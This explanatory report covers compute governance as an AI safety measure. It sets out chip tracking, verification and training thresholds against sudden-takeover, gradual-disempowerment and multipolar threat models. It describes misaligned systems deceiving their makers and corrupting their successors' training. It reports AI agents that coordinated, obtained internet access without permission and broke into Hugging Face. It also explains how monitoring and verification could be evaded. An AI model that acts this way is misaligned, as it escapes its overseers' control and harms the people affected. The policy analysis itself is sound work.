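# Compute governance as a safety measure under sudden, gradual and multipolar AI threats

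## What compute governance is and three ways an AI catastrophe could unfold

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the chips and data centres it depends on. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs AI systems, and by extension the chips that supply it. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, subsidise domestic chip factories, and write laws that impose duties above a certain amount of training compute. Researchers have proposed going further, with registers of AI chips, identity checks on people who rent them, and hardware that a regulator could disable remotely. How much these measures would protect against an AI catastrophe depends on how it would unfold, and researchers who worry about such a catastrophe disagree a good deal about that.

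### Counting compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards values that would have predicted better. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a long task. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a FLOP.

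A common rule of thumb gives the compute of a training run as C = 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out the corrections costs about 4 more. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

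C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If one Nvidia H100, a common unit for measuring AI hardware, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a well-run job, ten thousand of them would finish the run in about 17 days. The rule covers only pre-training. Post-training, in which developers refine the model on chosen examples or by trial and error, takes additional compute.

Inference involves only the prediction step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run takes as much compute as 30 billion such answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day uses that much in a month. Training therefore requires a lot of compute in one sustained effort, while inference can use more in total but can be split into very small pieces.

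### Four properties and four bottlenecks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues derive four useful properties from this difference.

Compute is detectable because frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, needs industrial sites. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its site needs permits and a large power connection. Satellite images can show most such buildings but not what the machines inside are computing, which may have nothing to do with AI. A determined state could also put a data centre underground at extra cost.

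Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, as a last resort by unplugging it. A chip also has finite throughput, so one user's work displaces another's. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, which could spread easily because it was only an idea.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking bandwidth. Talent, another input to AI, has no such measure.

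The last property is a concentrated supply chain, and here the picture of early 2024 needs some updating. Four steps matter most.

- Lithography. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, and in 2024 one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made all of them. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a lead of this kind is unlikely to have vanished since.
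- Fabrication. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives Taiwan's TSMC 72.5% of revenue from contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures cover chips of every sort, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. It does have competition at the leading edge: TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) has both Intel and Samsung bringing devices of the newest generation (2 nanometres) to market in the first quarter, ahead of TSMC.
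- High-bandwidth memory. AI processors need stacks of fast memory close beside them. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports estimates for the second quarter of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron (rounding takes the sum to 101). Two South Korean companies thus hold over four fifths of the market. China's CXMT does not appear in that list, although Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* credits it with 10% of the wider market for working memory, up from 4% a year earlier.
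- Chip design. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors above 90%. Of the four positions this one has probably aged most, since the figure leaves out custom AI chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, names AMD and Broadcom alongside Nvidia as the customers behind the demand for TSMC's advanced production.

A government with influence over these few companies can affect who receives new chips, but that influence does not extend to chips already in data centres.

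Sastry and colleagues identify three things a government can do with a compute governance measure. It can gain visibility, for instance by making cloud companies report very large jobs or by keeping an international chip registry. It can change how compute is allocated, either to favour defensive or public-interest work or to slow the whole field down. And it can enforce a rule, for example through physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, or through a design that lets a risky training run start only if several parties consent.

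They also explain why they would not rely only on regulating finished products. Running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and if thieves steal the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody can reliably find every computer running the model. Training is easier to oversee because it uses many chips in few places. This argument is good where the danger comes from what a particular model can do, but weaker where it comes from how much of the world's work models do. Sastry and colleagues also concede that controlling compute is less effective for small deployments and for narrow but dangerous models that need little of it.

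### Three threat models

In the stereotypical AI catastrophe, a system whose goals differ from those of its makers suddenly acts to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, possibly after deceiving its makers for some time. Older versions of this story often did not explain where that advantage would come from. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

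In the feedback loop they describe, AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, and this added research labor produces better AI systems, which add still more labor. When the improvements come from software alone, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. A better model can start work on its successor immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because of factories and construction. Several things could slow the loop, including a shortage of compute for experiments, though the evidence on that is mixed.

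A takeover is one of several possible outcomes. Chan and colleagues describe people losing the opportunity and the expertise to check what automated researchers do, misaligned systems corrupting the training of their successors, and a company or state using its lead to escape every check on its power. They also give reasons why events might unfold more slowly. Systems may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they become superhuman in general, and work that depends on physical laboratories and supply chains takes time. The sudden case therefore depends on a series of uncertain steps, though the first, the automation of AI research, is already under way.

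Outsiders would get little warning, because companies use the relevant systems internally first. Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting laws either miss this use or fail to specify what to report. Only a few actors matter, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm requires a large concentration of compute, at least at first. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. That compute is already installed, so restricting future chip sales would not affect it. Later, the harm may not require concentrated compute. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated with each other, obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues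 fear that more capable systems could keep running on machines their developer does not control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes a catastrophe that requires no jump in capability, plot or coordinated grab for power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to function. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers. If AI becomes the cheaper and better option for most tasks, these systems no longer depend on people in this way. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

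People might not stop this because whoever refuses to automate loses out to competitors, and because losses in one area weaken the defences in another. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. People might not even notice the problem, since the usual indicators may look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which output grows fast and people remain wealthy while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero.

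Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had described a related scenario. Large-scale trial and error is very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as lower reported crime or higher profit, but worse at achieving what those measures stand for. As more of society relies on such optimisation, the numbers improve but diverge from what people wanted, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the second part of his account, some of the systems may seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as doing so is useful to them. A war or serious cyberattack could then turn the gradual decline into a sudden collapse by setting off a chain of automation failures from which society does not recover. He adds that if people are good at fixing small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into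 acting.

The warning in this case is long but ambiguous, which for a regulator may be hardly better than no warning. Very many actors matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic, because they require no single system to misbehave and responsibility is spread over so many parties that ordinary accountability fails. The harm needs an enormous amount of compute in total, because AI has to do a large part of the world's work, but not much in any one place or for any one task, so no single training run or customer is the dangerous one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. That is awkward for compute governance, which is strongest upstream.

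Upstream policy is still relevant. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress, and limits on compute are one of the few proposals that could interrupt it. However, the gradual case is an argument from incentives, without decisive measurements to support it. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

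The third threat model concerns the number of actors more than the speed of events. In a multipolar world, many states or firms hold frontier-scale compute and none can set the rules for the rest. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the main one, companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do. Those that automate further win business from those that hesitate, until a web of automated firms trades mostly with itself and uses up resources that people need to live. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt and regulators who demand more reports. In that last version, countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom,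 while stricter ones relax their rules or lose significance.

These stories have invented endings, but they illustrate a general problem. If competition drives the process, then shutting down or reforming one company leaves a gap that another will fill. Critch suspects that changing the conditions for everybody may be easier than holding back one participant. Christiano made a similar remark about states that slow down and fall behind economically and militarily.

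The amount of warning varies between stories. The web of companies takes years to form. In a faster version, trading programs with no human managers dominate the economy within about a year. In another, two countries have set their weapons to retaliate automatically, and a sensor malfunction starts a war without warning. The actors who matter are all those who could replace one that drops out. Compute doesn't have to be concentrated in any one place. Each participant needs enough to compete, and in the faster story the programs buy it from human companies. The war needs hardly any compute beyond what the detection systems use.

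### Three questions for every lever

Each lever has to face the same three questions, and the threat models pull the answers in different directions.

Compute governance can help against a danger only if the danger involves compute that someone can see. All AI uses chips, so the amount has to stand out from ordinary business, and someone outside the company has to learn of it. A new cluster is more likely to meet these conditions than a change in how an existing cluster is used.

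Export controls work over years, as old chips wear out and are not replaced, while an order to halt a computing job could in principle work within hours. Whether either is fast enough to prevent harm depends on whether the harm develops over weeks or decades, and on whether anyone recognises it in time to act.

Compute governance would need to bind different actors in each case. In the sudden case, they may be a handful of companies, perhaps within reach of one or two governments. In the gradual case, they are nearly everyone who hands work to AI. In the multipolar case, they include states that never agreed to the rules and stand to gain when others follow them.

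## Tracking chips and verifying what they are used for

To enforce a rule about compute, a government has to know where the chips are and what they are computing. It could learn a good deal about their location with existing methods. Finding out what they are computing is much harder, and most of the tools for that exist only as designs.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have a working prototype or production system, and engineers could build "near-term" ones without new science. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible, but nobody has made them work, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to a product. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so unpublished work at chip companies could make some of them too pessimistic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues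 (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, address the harder problem of how a government could verify that another state is keeping its promises about large-scale AI, which they define as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months.

### From the factory to the data centre

In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make logic chips below 14 nanometres, according to Ansari, so the production records of a few companies would cover almost the whole supply of AI chips. Each H100 has cryptographic keys built in at the factory, which can serve as a hard-to-copy identity. Manufacturers know how many chips of each type they have made, but a government learns this only if it demands the figures. Without them, it can at least tell from satellite images and electricity use whether a known plant is running.

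Chips become harder to track after the first sale. Nvidia and its distributors know their own customers, but those customers may resell the chips. Analysts can already use customs statistics to spot countries that chips seem to pass through on their way elsewhere, although the statistics do not identify individual chips.

A chip registry would track every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Ansari rates this as a near-term measure. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check random samples and might exempt people who own only a few chips. Sampling works well against large diversions. If 5% of the chips on a list are missing, a random check of 100 has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, the chance is less than 10%. Chips sold before the registry began would also be hard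 to register, because nobody may know who has them now.

A registry contains what owners report, which may be false. To check a chip's location independently, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. Using several servers can narrow the area down. A slow reply proves little, since network congestion can also cause delays. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as near-term. A version that could withstand determined tampering still requires research and development.

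Nvidia already offers a similar free service, Fleet Intelligence. Owners install a program on their servers that, according to Nvidia, reports power use, temperature, utilisation and faults to the company's cloud. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, each chip also signs a statement confirming its identity and configuration. PC Guide, citing Reuters, writes that the service estimates location from signal delays, about as accurately as an internet address would allow. The software cannot switch a chip off, and TechSpot links this choice to customers' fears of a hidden kill switch.

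Nvidia first presented its Fleet Intelligence service as opt-in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips so far and that Nvidia has named no penalties for refusing. Nvidia also gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023.

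An operator who planned to divert chips would be unlikely to enrol them in location checks. A missing signal is informative only to someone who has a list of the chips that should be sending one, so location checks and a chip registry depend on each other.

Inspectors can also visit sites, count the chips and compare serial numbers. Ansari rates this as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Baker and colleagues suggest using security cameras to cover those gaps, and checking building plans during construction to make sure a site has no hidden rooms. Undeclared sites are harder to find, though an owner who hides one underground or underwater has to involve more contractors who might talk.

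### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory for American chips abroad. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the last lawmaker with a say had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays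 an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which largely undercuts the objection that tracking is infeasible.

The Chip Security Act would require less than its supporters suggest. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from a congressional committee that backs the Act, describes location checks as mandatory. The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and lets the department choose the mechanism, such as location signals or periodic audits. According to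 ZDNet Korea, the Act would not require anyone to build in tracking or a remote off-switch, and the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of the rules. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the good point that owners would have time to clear away the evidence unless audits came at random or on very short notice.

Even with perfect enforcement, officials would know only where an exported chip is, not what it computes. The Act also does not cover the American data centres where a sudden takeover might well begin.

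### Telling training from inference

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents, for how long and with what network connections, for billing. Ansari rates monitoring through these records as currently deployable. The records don't show what customers run on the chips, and they don't cover companies that own their machines.

An inspector who isn't allowed to see the code can still measure side effects such as power use and network traffic. In a typical large training run, all the chips process their share of the data and then exchange corrections before the next step, so power use and network traffic rise and fall regularly for weeks. When a model answers users, small groups of chips each run their own copy, and the load varies with the time of day. Producing text one token at a time also often keeps the memory busier than the arithmetic units. Ansari cites classifiers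 that used signals like these to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

At 95% accuracy, most alarms would be false if undeclared training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were undeclared training runs and the classifier were right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work or split it between providers. Ansari found no published measurement of the false alarm rate for monitoring by power use alone.

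Newer training methods further blur the difference between training and inference. A model that learns by trial and error spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference, and adjusts its weights in between. Even a correct classification may not help, because thousands of AI agents doing research inside a company, the activity that worries Chan and colleagues, would show up as inference. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification too coarse to complete any of their verification tasks and use it only as a supplement.

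### Records from inside the chip

Chip designers could build more detailed records into the hardware. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory access and network traffic, but engineers made these for debugging, and an owner could easily falsify them. One proposal that Ansari reviews would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each would count down an allowance of computation and stop the chip at zero unless a regulator had renewed it. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another proposal, FlexHEG, would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure and pass all data to and from the AI chip through it. Nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

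In proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during a run and records which data the model was trained on between them. A verifier picks some stretches at random, reruns them on trusted chips, and checks that each one produces the next saved snapshot. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, but no one has yet proved that a cheater couldn't construct a false training history.

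The table gives Ansari's ratings for all 20 mechanisms. Some appear twice because the rating depends on the version.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud usage records; workload classification with cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusal of service by cloud companies; export controls; reporting above a training threshold; limits on chipmaking equipment |
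| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion; know-your-customer checks; location checks by software; chip registry | Signed statements from existing commercial chips | External limits on cluster size; full controls on chip production |
| Requires R&D | On-chip metering of FLOP; tamper-resistant location hardware | Confidential proof of what a chip ran; proof of training; FlexHEG; signed statements that withstand a hostile state | Off-switches; remote slowdown; licences built into hardware |
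| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic consent | On-chip networking limits; remote shutdown that other states would accept |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A national regulator relies on them less because it can order companies to open their records.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to establish four claims: that declared AI work took place as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheater will target the weakest check. If a verifier would catch 90% of violations of the first three claims but only 20% of hidden data centres, its chance of catching a careful cheater is about 20%.

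Baker and colleagues then describe six layers, each of which could in principle establish all four claims on its own. The on-chip layer uses security features in the AI chips, which would run only approved system software and sign a certificate for each job. This layer gives the fullest view, but its security is doubtful. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in comparable features of its own and AMD's chips, and flaws in finished hardware are often impossible to repair. Ansari thinks the protection need not be perfect, as long as tampering costs companies more than complying and leaves traces when a state does it.

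Two further layers use separate devices that a verifier could attach to chips already in service. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so that analysts could compare it with the declared job. The strongest version of these taps requires a redesign of the hardware around the chips. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would let the verifier estimate how much computing a site has done and subtract the declared jobs to see how much is unaccounted for. If a site performs 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, roughly what 32,000 H100s can sustain, and the estimate may be off by 10%, then 10²⁵ FLOP could go unnoticed. That is more than the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section.

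The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage, which all depend on people. They need little new technology and could start soonest. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. A bill on chip smuggling that passed the US Senate would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected (Mangalorean, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). It is unclear how well these layers would work, because a violator can confine the secret to a small and loyal group. Baker and colleagues also point out that automation reduces the number of people involved, so a software intelligence explosion would remove witnesses just when they matter most.

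Baker and colleagues give no numerical ratings. They find a plausible answer to every difficulty they identify, but expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until much more research and testing is done.

### Trade secrets, privacy and sovereignty

Whoever monitors a company's chips may learn what its customers do or how it trains its models, or may obtain the model weights. Governments worry that foreign inspectors could gain the same kind of access. Ansari also expects many governments to reject any chip that another country can switch off.

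Collecting less information avoids some of the risk of exposing secrets. A cloud company can add up a customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Information about who owns chips and where they are is also less sensitive than information about what they are used for. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

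Checks on the work itself need stronger protection. With confidential computing, a developer supplies an encrypted model and an inspector supplies an encrypted test. A program that both have read in advance runs the test inside a protected part of the chip and releases only the result. A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits each come to 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal them this way, although a few well-chosen questions might still expose a smaller secret. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. According to Ansari, the protection on H100s did not yet extend to jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training, but Nvidia had indicated that later generations would support this.

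States that don't trust each other's chips could use a small "trusted cluster" instead. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected state guards the building and limits what information leaves it. For sensors and taps, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides can take apart. Remote shutdown might become more acceptable if several governments had to agree to it, but nobody has worked this out in detail. Some conflict will remain because limiting what a verifier can see also limits what it can prove.

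### How long a new security feature takes to spread

Features that need new hardware spread only as fast as new chips arrive. For example, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the signed statements work only on later chips.

Suppose that the world's AI compute grows by a factor g each year, that from some date every new chip has the feature, and that the old chips stay in use. After t years the total is gᵗ times the original stock, of which the old chips still make up 1. So:

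share of compute with the feature = 1 − 1/gᵗ

The share reaches one half when the stock has doubled. Ansari quotes an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and the last column below adds this time.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Years to half | Years to nine tenths | Years to half, with development |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.2 to 5.7 |
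| × 2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| × 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 to 4.6 |

The growth rate of the stock is uncertain because there is no public register of chips. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped 0.5 million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, but early sales of a new model rise faster than the stock as a whole. Recent growth has probably been closer to the two lower rows than to the top one. The estimate in Ansari allows four more years after development for sufficiently wide deployment. This agrees with the formula if the aim is near-complete coverage, because four years at one doubling a year give 94%.

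These times are optimistic because they assume that all new compute has the feature. If only 70% has it, because some makers are beyond the reach of the rule, reaching half of all compute takes 1.8 years at one doubling a year instead of 1.0. If the figure is below 50%, the share never reaches half. Ansari expects that control over chipmaking may spread to more countries by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Development and deployment together take 5.5 to 8 years, so even a project that began in spring 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

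Getting the feature onto chips that supply a majority of the world's compute may also be the wrong target. If total compute doubles every year, the older chips without the feature supply only an eighth of it after three years, but that is still as much compute as the whole world had when the feature came out.

A sudden takeover unfolds within weeks or months. If chips with the feature began shipping on the day of the first warning, three months later they would make up 16% of the world's compute if total compute doubled every year and 24% if it tripled. On-chip protection against a sudden takeover therefore has to be in place years before the first warning.

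The world average matters less if only a handful of developers need monitoring. They tend to buy the newest chips first, and a rule for their largest sites could take effect sooner. Forcing owners to replace older chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of 4 million H100s at $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid that cost, but someone would have to develop them and install perhaps millions. A government with only months to act would have to rely on inspectors, informants, usage records and whatever software the existing chips can run.

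## Training thresholds and licences granted before a run starts

Knowing where the chips are helps only if there is a rule about what their owners may do with them. So far, most of these rules rely on a training threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The duty ranges from filing a report to waiting for a licence, and one detailed proposal would ban large runs. European and American law still imposes only the lighter duties.

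### Thresholds in law

| Rule | Training threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, guard against theft, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; above the revenue line, also publish a safety framework | In force |
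| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about planned and current runs, share safety test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Prepare a safety plan and a means of shutdown before training, hire an outside auditor every year | Vetoed in September 2024 |

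At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run job, 10,000 H100s take about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes 100,000 H100s.

None of these rules requires permission before training. Under the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before the run begins. The developer can start training without waiting for a reply, though the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. SB 1047 would have come closest to a licence because it required developers to have a safety plan before training, but no official had to approve the plan. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

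The laws in force also concentrate on models that companies have released to the public. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, applies to its released models and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach as the laws of California and New York. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes all three as transparency bills, which the AI company Anthropic supported.

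The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also estimate that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could plausibly examine that many applications one by one, but hundreds would be much harder.

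### Is compute a good enough measure?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter because it correlates with what a model can do, outsiders can check it, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when there is no model to test yet. They would use the threshold to pick out models for closer examination, then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what precautions the developer must take. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and advise regulators not to base precautions on it alone.

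Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects current thresholds to fail even at this modest task. Data and methods improve, so small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. A fixed threshold therefore covers many ordinary models and misses some dangerous ones. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

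The disagreement matters more for licences than for reports. If a threshold covers a harmless model, a reporting rule takes some of the developer's time, while a licensing rule may delay or prevent a useful product. If a licensing threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody examines that model before it is trained. Heim and Koessler make a good case for the European rule, but their argument does not justify a ban based only on compute.

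Anthropic seems to accept part of Hooker's criticism. The regulatory framework it published in June 2026 would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw their models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants a yearly review of these criteria and an eventual move from compute to capability thresholds, since the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

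### The case for control before training

Sastry and colleagues argued earlier that a government can oversee training more easily than use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) bases much of its case for early control on how many more chips training needs: a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but one copy can run on a few. The weights of the top openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

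Barnett rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because even a government that had destroyed every copy might be unable to prove this to a rival, who would then have a reason to keep or build a similar model. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or speed up AI research enough to produce a successor that does. A model of the second kind could find better algorithms through inference alone, without another large training run. This kind matters most for a sudden takeover, because a regulator who waits for visible harm may find that the next few generations of models already exist.

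The argument is strong when the danger is theft or publication of the weights, but weaker when the danger is the developer's own use of the model. The millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues worry about would need the same kind of data centre as training, so a government could still find and restrict those sites after the model exists. Proving deletion is also mainly a problem between states. A government can search a domestic company's premises and question its staff, and it may accept less than proof.

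### How a licence would work

No published law contains a full licensing procedure for training runs, but companies' internal rules and various proposals supply most of the parts. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It declares these figures together with the site, the number of chips and the dates. The regulator works out the compute:

6 × 3 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

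Pre-training the declared model on 20,000 H100s would take about 52 days, so the regulator can check whether the developer's stated hardware and dates fit the model. Post-training would require additional compute. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer needs a licence.

The developer then has to predict what the model will be able to do. It can train a series of much smaller models, measure how they improve with compute, and extend the curve. This works best for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, and T is the number of tokens in the test, then:

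perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of ln p over all tokens)

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds shared across the industry, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, and lower is better. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 half the time and 1/9 the other half has a perplexity of 6, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

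Perplexity has some weaknesses as a legal measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values that OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Even with an accurate prediction of perplexity, a regulator would not know whether the model will be able to break into a hospital network or whether it will obey its operators.

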